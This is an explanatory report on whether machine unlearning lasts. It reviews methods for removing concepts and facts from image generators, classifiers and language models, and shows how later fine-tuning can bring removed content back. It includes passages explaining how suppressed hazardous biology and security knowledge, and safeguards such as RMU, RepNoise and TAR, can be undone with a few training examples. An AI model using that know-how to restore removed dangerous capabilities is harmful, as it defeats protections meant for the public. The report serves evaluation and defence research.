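# Does machine unlearning last? Testing whether removed content returns when a model learns new concepts

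## What unlearning does, and why later training can undo it

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen content, such as one person's photographs or the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but keeps its other abilities. Interest grew from around 2016, when European privacy law gave people a right to have their data erased, and researchers later applied the idea to image generators and language models. Developers mostly test a removal once, right after making it, but the model usually keeps changing, and further training on quite different material can bring the removed content back.

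Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image generator, produces a recognisable Jennifer Aniston when a user types "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston". In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied a removal method called MACE to this model, and the same prompt stopped producing the actress. They then trained the edited model a little further on pictures of other celebrities, picked at random, and the prompt produced Aniston again.

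Nobody intended this training to undo the unlearning. The new pictures could hardly have taught the model what Aniston looks like, so it probably still held most of what it needed to draw her, and MACE had only blocked access to it. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the effect concept resurgence. A broader term, which also covers language models, is benign relearning. It means recovery caused by later training on data that does not contain the removed content and that nobody chose in order to restore it. In this report, "release" means the moment after unlearning and before any further training, and a "later update" is any training after unlearning, whatever its purpose.

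### Retraining the model or editing it

Unlearning splits a model's training data into a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the goal that, after unlearning, the model should behave like one trained only on the retain set.

In exact unlearning, the developer discards the model, deletes the forget set and trains a new model on the remaining data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal formally as requiring that training on some data and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data end with different weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so comparing two models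 weight by weight doesn't show what data they were trained on.

The same authors also proposed SISA, a scheme that achieves the exact result with less computation. It divides the data into separate shards, trains one small model per shard and combines their answers by vote. When a deletion request comes in, only the model whose shard held that person's data needs retraining, and saved checkpoints shorten even that. But a developer has to train this way from the start. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a scheme can't be added afterwards to a large model trained in the ordinary way. That leaves full retraining, which few developers would do for one person's request. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the original training of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, took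 about 1.7 million GPU-hours.

In practice, nearly everyone uses approximate unlearning, which means editing the finished model's weights to try to bring it close to the model that retraining would have produced. For some simpler kinds of model, there are proofs of how close the edited model gets. These proofs tend to need the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the training loss, which Zhang and colleagues say is infeasible to compute for large language models. Most methods used on generative models come with no guarantee.

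### Examples and concepts

All of this assumes that somebody can list the forget set, which is feasible for one user's account records but mostly not for a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes its aim from older unlearning because a model may have learned a visual concept, such as an artist's style, from a "large and unknown subset" of its training data.

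Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character it can find, but if photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween remain, the model can still learn the suit from them. The developer could also delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure. That might well work, but it would remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. There is no correct stopping point in between, because "Spiderman" is a pattern the model learned across many pictures, and no particular group of files contains it. Privacy requests raise a milder version of the problem. For example, it may be unclear whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers another family's snapshot with that person in the background.

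Capabilities are even harder to remove than knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a piece of knowledge, which can be fairly local, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces. A model that has lost a particular software exploit might work it out again from basic programming concepts that no one would want to remove.

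Methods for unlearning concepts therefore tend to skip the training data. The forget set is just a name, a short description or a sample of text on the topic, and a concept counts as removed when the model no longer responds to prompts about it. This is convenient, but it is far from Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of removal.

### How the main methods work

Most of these methods are forms of fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training program computes a loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is), shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It pairs a weight matrix $W$ with two thin matrices, $B$ and $D$, and the model computes with $W + BD$. If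 $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while $B$ and $D$ at rank 8 hold 16,000 in total, few enough for hobbyists to train.

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method for language models, reverses fine-tuning. It raises the loss on the forget set, so the model gives the original text less and less probability. The loss has no upper limit, and the push to raise it stays about as strong on text the model has already stopped producing. With enough steps, the whole model collapses and produces gibberish.

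Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues designed as a repair, multiplies the gradient-ascent push on each example by a weight

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}, \qquad r=\frac{\text{probability of the text now}}{\text{probability before unlearning}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the text becomes unlikely, so the method eases off on what it has already dealt with. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

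*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. RMU changes the model's internal activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It trains a few layers to push their activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, so that later layers receive noise. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

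Image generators like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and clean it up step by step, at each step predicting what noise to subtract, given the prompt. ESD, the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keeps a frozen copy of the model and asks it for two predictions, $\epsilon_{\text{concept}}$ with the concept's name as prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ with an empty one. It then fine-tunes the working copy so that the concept's name yields

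$$\epsilon_{\text{blank}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}}-\epsilon_{\text{blank}}),$$

which is the blank-prompt prediction pushed somewhat further away from the concept, with $\eta$ setting how far.

Unified concept editing (UCE) changes a model's weights directly, without training. The method, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), edits only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, where the words of the prompt enter the image network. These matrices turn each word into "keys" and "values" (roughly, where in the picture the word applies and what it contributes there). The new matrices are chosen to map an artist's name to the old output for "art", or "nudity" to the old output for an empty prompt, while preserving the old outputs for a list of protected concepts. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution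 in matrix algebra, and the edit takes less than a minute.

MACE, the method in the Aniston case, is a hybrid of closed-form edits and LoRA modules. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *MACE* that the other words in a prompt pick up information about the name. The method therefore starts with a closed-form edit that makes those words behave as if the prompt had contained a generic term instead of the name. A separate LoRA module for each concept then reduces the attention between the name and the matching region of the picture, and a final closed-form step merges the modules into one set of weights.

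### Why models keep changing

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive for a deletion request, and for nearly every other change too. Developers who want a model to cover newer facts or draw better hands fine-tune the existing one instead. Users who download a model fine-tune it for their own purposes, and the next removal request changes the weights again. Bourtoule and colleagues noted in 2019 that data pipelines are often not static, with new data arriving regularly to refine existing models. A removal is therefore of little use unless it survives training that the person who made it neither ran nor foresaw.

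### Deleted or only suppressed

Whether unlearning can survive later training depends on what the method did to the content. It may have deleted the content from the weights, or only suppressed it, so that the weights still carry it but it no longer appears in the model's outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels, from behavioural suppression, through knowledge that is weakened but partly there, to true forgetting, which it calls an open challenge for large language models.

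A method's purpose is a poor guide to whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by intention, putting gradient ascent and NPO among those meant to remove knowledge and RMU among those meant to suppress it. But they note that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything. Its loss function in effect only rewards the model for being wrong whenever the forget-set prompt appears, and a model can do that by recognising the prompt and answering badly. They also argue that LoRA cannot truly erase knowledge under any loss, because the base weights stay frozen. This is plainly right for an add-on that a user can detach. It is less clear for MACE, which merges its modules into the weights, though even there the merge makes only a small change to a model that had learned the concept thoroughly.

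Testing a model's outputs at release cannot show whether unlearning has removed the content, because very different weights can give the same outputs on any list of test prompts. The simplest example is a single artificial neuron whose output is $\max(0,\; w\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights that detect some feature and $b$ a bias that sets the threshold. If $b$ is lowered far enough, the neuron outputs zero on every test input, as it would if $w$ had been wiped. But $w$ is unchanged, so raising $b$ again restores the response without any new example of the feature. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) analyses small networks of this kind, and warns that they do not establish how unlearning behaves in large language models.

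Cleverer prompts at release can reveal that a model is suppressing content, but if the model passes them all, that shows only that those prompts failed to recover it. A later update changes the weights directly. Two models that were indistinguishable at release can behave differently after the same hour of fine-tuning, because one needs a small weight change to produce the content again, while the other would have to learn it from scratch.

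The 2023 ESD paper presented its method as a way to remove concepts "permanently", in contrast to safety filters, which anyone with the code can switch off. The contrast is fair because an edited model has no filter to disable, but the removed concepts may still be recoverable from the model.

### Where permanence matters

Suppression is sometimes enough. In a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, as Bogen and colleagues recount, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states and did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. But a person who asks a company to erase personal data under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may reasonably expect the data to be gone for good. Barez and colleagues observe that such laws treat deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while what happens inside a model is a question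 of degree. (How far the article reaches into trained models is itself still in dispute.)

The copyright risk comes from the model's outputs. If a company stops its model from drawing a protected character and later updates the model for an unrelated reason, the model may start producing infringing pictures again without the company knowing.

Of the arguments for unlearning, the safety argument depends most on the removal being permanent. Li and colleagues recommend unlearning over merely training a model to refuse because a user who tricks an unlearned model past its refusals will find no hazardous knowledge. That is true if the knowledge has been deleted, but if it has only been suppressed, a business that downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own harmless documents could restore it, and would have little reason to check. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether responsibility would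 then lie with the developer who published the model as safe or the user who unknowingly undid the unlearning, and they leave the question open.

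## Setting the standard: a model that never had the content

Suppose a company removes one woman's biography from a language model, and the model's score on questions about her drops to 10%. The company then fine-tunes the model on a year of news, and the score rises to 25%. The removed biography may be returning, but the news itself could also explain the rise. It may have mentioned the woman, so the model learned about her again, as any model would. Or it may have covered only people and places connected with her. A model that reads about her brother and the town where they grew up can guess her surname and birthplace without ever reading about her.

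Neither would be a failure of unlearning. The company could prevent fresh teaching by dropping every article that names her, but inference is harder to rule out because almost any article might contain a helpful fact. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason experiments on language models are hard to interpret, since some of what a model recovers may be knowledge it would have worked out anyway.

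The fair comparison is with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The tester gives it the same later update as the unlearned model, using identical data, settings and number of steps. The reference never had the removed content, so the unlearned model's recovery counts as a return only where it exceeds the reference's gains on that content.

### Leakage and the release gap

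Let $U$ be the unlearned model's score on the forget set and $G$ the reference's score, with 0 marking release and 1 marking the end of the update. Leakage is the unlearned model's rise minus the reference's rise:

$$L=(U_1-U_0)-(G_1-G_0).$$

The formula comes from *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026), which applies it to knowledge graphs. It is needed there because the facts are so predictable from one another that even the reference model, which never had the deleted facts, infers some of them.

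Leakage measures change, so it doesn't show how much of the content the model still has at the end. For that, the terms need regrouping:

$$L=(U_1-G_1)-(U_0-G_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_1-G_1=(U_0-G_0)+L.$$

The final gap between the two models is the gap at release plus the leakage. The cases below use invented scores, in percent, to show how these two parts can differ.

| Invented case | $U_0 \to U_1$ | $G_0 \to G_1$ | Release gap | Leakage | Final gap |
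|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content returns | 10 → 60 | 10 → 25 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Content never left | 60 → 65 | 10 → 25 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| Removal overshot | 0 → 25 | 10 → 25 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

In the top row, the unlearned model matches the reference at release and would pass any test run that day. The update then raises its score by 50 points. The same data raises the reference's score by 15 points, so the other 35 are leakage, which accounts for the entire final gap between the two models.

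The method in the middle row removed very little, even though its leakage is negative. The model scored 60 at release, so it had less room to rise than the reference did. It ends up 40 points above the reference, which is worse than the model that leaked. Ranking these methods by leakage alone would put this one first, and a method that did nothing might get the best score of all.

Overshoot can also make leakage misleading, though less seriously. Some methods push a model below the level of one that never saw the content, for example by training it to give wrong answers. If a later update repairs this damage, leakage is positive even though the model has only reached the reference level. Leakage therefore needs to be reported with the release gap, whether that gap is positive or negative.

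### Atypical airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues ran this comparison on models small enough to retrain. Their main experiment uses ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained the classifier for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, and chose 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs as the forget set. They applied a dozen unlearning methods, three of them their own, for 100 epochs each, and trained a reference model from scratch on the other 49,500 photographs.

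The researchers then trained every model, including the reference, for ten more epochs on the retain set. In some runs they mixed in 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs and scored the models on the rest of those photographs. Without any forgotten photographs, this step is ordinary further training on data already used to train the model, although the researchers describe it as an attack.

The choice of photographs mattered a great deal. If the forget set consists of typical airplanes, the reference classifies nearly all of them correctly without having trained on them, because it trained on thousands of similar ones. The unlearned models do too, so accuracy can't show whether they kept any trace of those photographs. A random selection gives almost the same result, since most airplanes in the collection are typical.

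The researchers therefore picked the least typical airplanes, using published scores of how consistently models recognise each image. The reference model gets fewer than half of these right, so a model that gets nearly all of them right must have learned them in training. This leaves a gap of some 50 points in which a return of the removed content could show up. Any test of this kind needs a reference model that does clearly worse on the forget set than the original model did.

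Several methods did well on these photographs at release, including SCRUB, which trains a model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere, and Circuit Breakers, which, like RMU, works on the model's internal activations. Both brought accuracy down to around 50%, close to the reference. After the ten epochs on the retain set, their accuracy was nearly 100%, while the reference's had hardly changed. This is the pattern in the top row of the invented table, now seen in real models, with leakage of roughly 50 points even though the update included none of the forgotten photographs. When the forget set was 500 atypical images from all ten classes, accuracy again rose to nearly 100% for many methods, while the reference's stayed very low.

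Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a membership-inference test, which uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the model trained on it. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 52.2% of the time on the reference and 51.6% on SCRUB, so by this measure SCRUB left no more trace of the images than retraining did. The researchers acknowledge that the test was simple and that a stronger one might have caught the problem. They also tried storing the weights at lower precision, which can bring removed knowledge back in language models, but the airplanes returned only after further training.

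The paper reports a single run of each experiment, on the grounds that the differences are large and stable. That seems fair for a jump of 50 points, but it leaves the ranking of methods with similar results less certain.

### Old data and new data

Training on the retain set is a somewhat unusual update because the model has already been trained on every image in it, alongside the forgotten ones. To test how much this matters, Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with CIFAR-10's test images, which the SCRUB model had never been trained on. They also tried a heavily compressed version of those images.

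Recovery was strongest with the retain set and a little weaker with unseen images. The gap appeared mainly when the update contained few or no forgotten photographs, and it shrank as the researchers added more. The original training data therefore seems to help, but recovery can happen without it.

A developer who refreshes a model will often mix old training data with the new so that the model keeps its existing abilities, and this experiment suggests that the old data makes the removed content more likely to return. A user who downloads the model usually has only new data. But the test images came from the same ten classes as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the new data covers an unrelated subject.

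### Distance from the original weights

The methods that failed had something in common, which was that they barely changed the model. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this with the ordinary straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_O$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_U$,

$$\lVert \theta_U-\theta_O\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_{U,i}-\theta_{O,i})^2}.$$

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling (which gives the images to be forgotten random labels) all left the model's weights close to where they started, and the removed content returned almost completely. Methods that moved the weights further tended to resist its return better.

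A related check, linear mode connectivity, looks at what lies between the two models. The tester builds a series of blends,

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_O+\alpha\,\theta_U,$$

with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and measures the accuracy of each. If accuracy stays high all the way, the unlearned model is in effect still in the same valley as the original, and further training can slide it back. If accuracy collapses in the middle, a barrier separates the two. The researchers found a barrier between the original and the reference, even though both had started from the same random weights. They found none between the original and SCRUB.

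Both checks need only the original and the unlearned model, so a developer can run them without retraining anything. Distance predicted resistance more reliably, but it is still only a warning sign. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Swapping hundreds would move the weights far from the original without removing any content. A short distance is therefore a reason to expect the content to return, but a long distance is weak evidence of removal unless the model also passes the update test.

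### Methods that push the weights away

The researchers built three unlearning methods from these observations. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg also trains on the retain set, but its loss rewards distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) is meant to create a barrier between the original model and the current one by raising the loss of the model whose weights are halfway between theirs.

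Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted recovery on CIFAR-10 much better than the earlier methods. CBFT created a barrier but did less well. The researchers suspect it did less well because it acts on the model's outputs and changes the weights only indirectly. CBFT did resist recovery considerably on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

Weight Distortion resisted leakage only relative to other methods. After 100 epochs of it, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was 45.8%, and the update raised it to 58.6%. Because the reference model's accuracy hardly changes, that is still about 13 points of leakage. An older method, which the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, fine-tunes on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. Its accuracy on the airplanes rose from 41.8% to 66.1%.

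The same method gives a real example of content that was never removed. After a single epoch of catastrophic forgetting, the model still correctly classified 100% of the airplanes it was meant to forget, and 99.99% after the update. The unlearning had removed nothing, so the score didn't rise.

Siddiqui and colleagues also used Imagenette, a collection of higher-resolution photographs. For this dataset they reported the reference model's scores, so the whole calculation is possible. The update again uses only the retain set, and the figures are percentages or percentage points.

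| Model | Release | After update | Release gap | Leakage | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 67.5 | 63.5 | | | |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 29.9 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 16.9 | −6.6 | 10.3 |

SCRUB's raw rise is 7.7 points, but the reference lost 4 points under the same training, so its leakage is larger than the raw rise. Weight Dist Reg has negative leakage but still finishes 10 points above the reference, because it had removed so little at release.

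This last result exposes an ambiguity in how the paper defines success. The paper first requires that an update raise the unlearned model's accuracy by no more than it raises the reference's, then restates this as a requirement that the unlearned model not end up more accurate than the reference. These requirements are equivalent only when the release gap is zero. On Imagenette, Weight Dist Reg meets the first but not the second.

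Relying on the smaller numbers in this table would be unwise. The four release scores are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests the researchers scored the models on only 77 photographs. Each photograph would then account for 1.3 points, and the negative leakage of Weight Dist Reg would amount to about five photographs in one run.

The added resistance came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model that unlearning had barely changed classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. Weight Distortion lowered this to 86.0%, and the later update raised it to 89.6%. Across methods, the researchers found that the most resistant were also the least accurate. This could mean that such a model resists only because it has collapsed, with general damage stopping it from learning anything. The Weight Distortion results are at least partial evidence against this, since test accuracy rose by nearly 4 points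 during the update while most of the removal held.

Computing time is another drawback. Each 100-epoch unlearning run took about 2.5 hours, and training the original model took about 3, so a developer with that much time might as well retrain. More usefully, Weight Distortion gave similar protection after a single epoch. The figure for the forgotten airplanes rose from 43.5% to 61.1% after the update. Catastrophic forgetting needed the full 100 epochs for comparable protection.

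The methods also need tuning for each model. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the researchers moved to ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, and kept the old settings.

TAR, which was designed to help language models withstand this kind of fine-tuning, did even worse. The researchers applied it as a second stage to models that SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or Weight Distortion had already unlearned, and it added no resistance to any of them. Using Weight Dist Reg or CBFT as the second stage instead helped substantially, except after Weight Distortion, which was already resistant. This means success on one kind of model is weak evidence of success on another, though it doesn't refute TAR's results on language models.

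### When a whole class stays gone

A different experiment on the same image collections seems to show the opposite. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, removed whole classes from ResNet-50, a larger classifier. To remove the CIFAR-10 deer class, they pasted a patch from an airplane picture over the part of each deer photograph that looked most like an antler and labelled the result "airplane". Fine-tuning the model on these pictures and the other nine classes reduced its accuracy on deer to zero.

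They then trained the model for ten more epochs on the retained classes. Accuracy on unseen deer photographs rose to just 3.9%. In CIFAR-100, accuracy on the removed class "boy" stayed at 0%. The update was as long as the one in the airplane experiment and used the same kind of data, but accuracy on the removed classes barely recovered.

Much of the difference probably lies in what the retained data teaches. Siddiqui and colleagues removed 500 airplanes and left 4,500 in the retain set, so the update kept training the model to recognise airplanes. Chang and colleagues left no picture with the label "deer". A classifier gives every class a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p$, and for a picture $x$ of anything other than a deer, the standard training loss has the slope

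$$\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial z_{\text{deer}}}=p(\text{deer}\mid x)>0.$$

Training moves scores against the slope, so every retained picture pushes the deer score down a little. The deer scores of deer photographs can still rise indirectly, because all the classes share the same internal features, and this may explain the 3.9%. The update helped to maintain the removal here, whereas it worked against the removal in the airplane experiment.

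The removal method differed as well. Chang and colleagues trained the model to give deer one particular wrong answer, and it called 97.4% of unseen deer airplanes, with high confidence. Nothing in the retained data corrects that mistake. A wrong label on an atypical airplane is easier to correct, because the retained data includes thousands of correctly labelled airplanes. Neither team ran the other's task, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the method and how much from the data.

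A model with zero accuracy on deer can still have an internal picture of a deer. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, removed classes from CIFAR-10 with ten existing methods and then adjusted only the classifier's last layer, using only artificial data. Average accuracy on the removed class rose from about 0% to 95% with one of the methods, DELETE, and from about 1% to 96% with another, Bad Teacher. The earlier layers had evidently kept the class well separated from the others, and unlearning had mostly changed how the last layer used their output.

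The reference model's accuracy on deer also rose, from zero to 33% on average, although it had never seen the class. Features learned from cats and horses evidently help somewhat with deer. Subtracting that gain leaves about 62 points of leakage for the two methods. Negative Gradient+ ended at 23%, below the reference. A method that simply fine-tuned on the retained classes ended at 32%, so its leakage is about zero, even though the raw rise alone would have looked alarming.

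Chang and colleagues found a smaller excess when they put the removed class back into the training data. After one epoch, their model recognised 99.0% of deer and the reference model 96.3%. For "boy", the figures were 63% and 52% after one epoch, and 71% and 62% after ten. Because the class was deliberately retaught, most of the rise is not evidence about the removal, but the formula still applies and gives 11 points of leakage for "boy" after one epoch. That class has only 100 test photographs, so this figure is rough. The researchers say their results do not establish permanent erasure.

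The two experiments are therefore compatible. Whether content returns depends on whether the update exercises it. A classifier with a fixed list of labels is an unusually favourable case for unlearning, because each retained example counts as evidence against the removed class. An image generator gets no such evidence, since training it on pictures of other celebrities under their own names does not teach it what to draw for "Jennifer Aniston". That training does exercise the ability to draw famous faces, so in that respect her case looks more like the airplanes than the deer.

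### When retraining is unaffordable

All of these reference models took little compute to train. Siddiqui and colleagues could train a ResNet-18 in about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Training a large language model or a commercial image generator takes far more compute, so a tester needs a substitute for the reference model.

One option is to invent the content. TOFU, a benchmark for language models, consists of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The tester fine-tunes an existing model on all 200 and then unlearns some of them. The reference is the same starting model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Nobody had written about these people before, so this is a true reference for the unlearned ones, and it takes only one short training run. Fazel and colleagues cite a finding by Yoon and colleagues that a language model retrained without the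 fictional authors regains none of the facts under benign fine-tuning. In that case, $G_1-G_0$ is zero and the raw rise equals the leakage.

But the model learned these facts late and briefly, from a few thousand neat question-and-answer pairs. A model learns about a real person from many documents throughout its training, and connects those facts with other things it knows. A test on invented authors can't show how well a method removes that kind of knowledge. It also leaves out inference, which is part of the difficulty with real people.

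Another option is to train a pair of small models, one with the content and one without, and run the whole procedure on them. This allows real content and a true reference, but it can't show whether the result holds for the large model. The airplane study gives reason for doubt, since doubling the model's size was enough to undo Weight Dist Reg at its old settings. Lower precision also affects small image classifiers and large language models differently, and Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that size is the reason. A small pair is useful for finding and discarding fragile methods, but a method that holds up there should still be tested on the large model.

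The tester can also stay with the large model and look for comparable content that was never in its training data, such as a person who became known only after the developer collected the data. If $C$ is the model's score on this control content, then

$$(U_1-U_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

estimates the leakage, with the control's rise standing in for the reference's. This catches an update that improves the model's guesses about everyone. It relies on the control being about as easy to infer from the new data as the removed content is, and nobody can verify that without the reference. A control actress who happens to resemble someone in the update would gain more than Aniston should. Several controls are better than one, because the spread among them gives some idea of the error. Their scores at release are also only a loose guide to $G_0$, so the release gap remains uncertain. And the developer has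 to be sure that the control really was absent, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on much of the public web.

A tester with none of these can still report the raw rise, but it can understate leakage because the same update can lower the reference's score. On Imagenette, the reference lost 4 points, so SCRUB's raw rise was a third smaller than its leakage.

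## Building the test: which later training to run and how to read it

Once the tester has a reference model or a substitute, they have to choose the later update. Nobody can run every kind of training a model might receive after release, so a practical compromise is a series of updates that starts with data unrelated to the removed content and moves to data more closely related to it. The table applies this to an invented case, a language model from which the developer has removed the biographies of 100 politicians.

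| Later training | Example | If the content returns | If it stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated new data | Recipes | The removal is so shallow that almost any user could undo it | Closer data may still bring it back |
| New concepts from the same domain | Biographies of other politicians | Ordinary updates are likely to undo the removal | The removal survives a common kind of accident |
| Closely related data | News about the politicians' relatives and parties | The model may have recovered the facts or inferred them, and only the reference can tell | Good evidence, provided the model can still learn |
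| Part of the forget set | 80 of the biographies, with the test on the other 20 | The weights still held the other 20 | Strong evidence, though the model could be hiding each fact separately |
| The whole forget set | All 100 biographies | Little, since any working model can learn them again | The model may be damaged |

The unrelated and same-domain updates resemble what ordinary users do, so they test most directly whether a removal will last. Hardly anyone would retrain a model on most of its forget set by accident, but doing so deliberately is a good diagnostic for content that the weights still hold.

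### From unrelated data to the forget set

Some unlearning methods fail when the model is later trained on data unrelated to the removed content. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored the original performance after unlearning with RMU or another method, LLMU. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They found that training on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's harmful answers.

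TAR, the defence that added nothing in the airplane experiments, failed when later training used data from the same domain as the removed content. Its developers had applied it to hazardous biology, and training on biology text that they wanted the model to keep largely restored the hazardous-biology score. Training on a few examples can also be enough to restore a score. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that originally scored 64.4% on hazardous-biology questions, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after training on five retained examples.

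Results from one kind of update don't reliably carry over to another. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, reviewed twelve methods and found that their weaknesses differed substantially between relearning within the removed domain and fine-tuning outside it. Later training data can also resemble the unlearning data in form as well as subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to sentence structure as an overlooked cause of these failures. Feng and colleagues found that models needed fewer examples to recover removed content when the later data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions in both. A test that varies only the subject could miss these effects.

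If the later training uses data closely related to the removed content, it may itself teach the model the answers. Feng and colleagues showed this using Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, which therefore could not have known TOFU's fictional authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the same collection rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like removed knowledge returning. Yoon and colleagues' finding that a retrained model regains nothing about these authors may therefore not hold for multiple-choice tests.

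Training on the whole forget set mostly measures how fast the model learns it. The reference model will also learn the content if training is long enough, so the final score can't separate old knowledge from new. Speed is also hard to interpret, because some defences slow down fine-tuning without removing anything. Deeb and Roger (2024) also point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no obvious number of training steps below which the knowledge must have been there already.

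A retrained model provides the missing baseline. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports such a comparison on TOFU. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO relearned the removed authors rapidly. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, relearned them more slowly, but still faster than the retrained model. However, the comparison sets every model's starting score to zero, so it doesn't show how much each model retained at release.

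### Holding some facts back

Deeb and Roger designed a test that retrains a model on forgotten content without reteaching the facts it measures. The tester collects facts that are independent of one another, splits them at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, and makes the model unlearn both. The tester then retrains the model on $T$ and scores it on $V$.

One of their fact collections gives the years of twentieth-century events. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. If retraining a model on the first date also brings back the second, the weights must have held the second date all along. This can happen because many methods seem to suppress all the forgotten facts in the same way, so training on some of them lifts the suppression from the rest.

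The underlying definition of removal is strict. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

In other words, the unlearned weights contain no information about the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training.

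Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They used RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on random wrong answers. Each collection had 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and the main results come from models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after the same retraining}}.$$

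For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. These facts included historical dates and answers to general exam and hazardous-knowledge questions.

Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate, since the questions have four options and a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. The model has then regained 28 of the original 35 points above chance, which is still about 80%.

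The same point affects how to read the results from their fourth collection, which paired invented people with birth years. Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on these facts before unlearning them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored 90%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 28%, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. The researchers suspect that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning is superficial and easier to erase. If they are right, that is another reason not to rely on TOFU alone.

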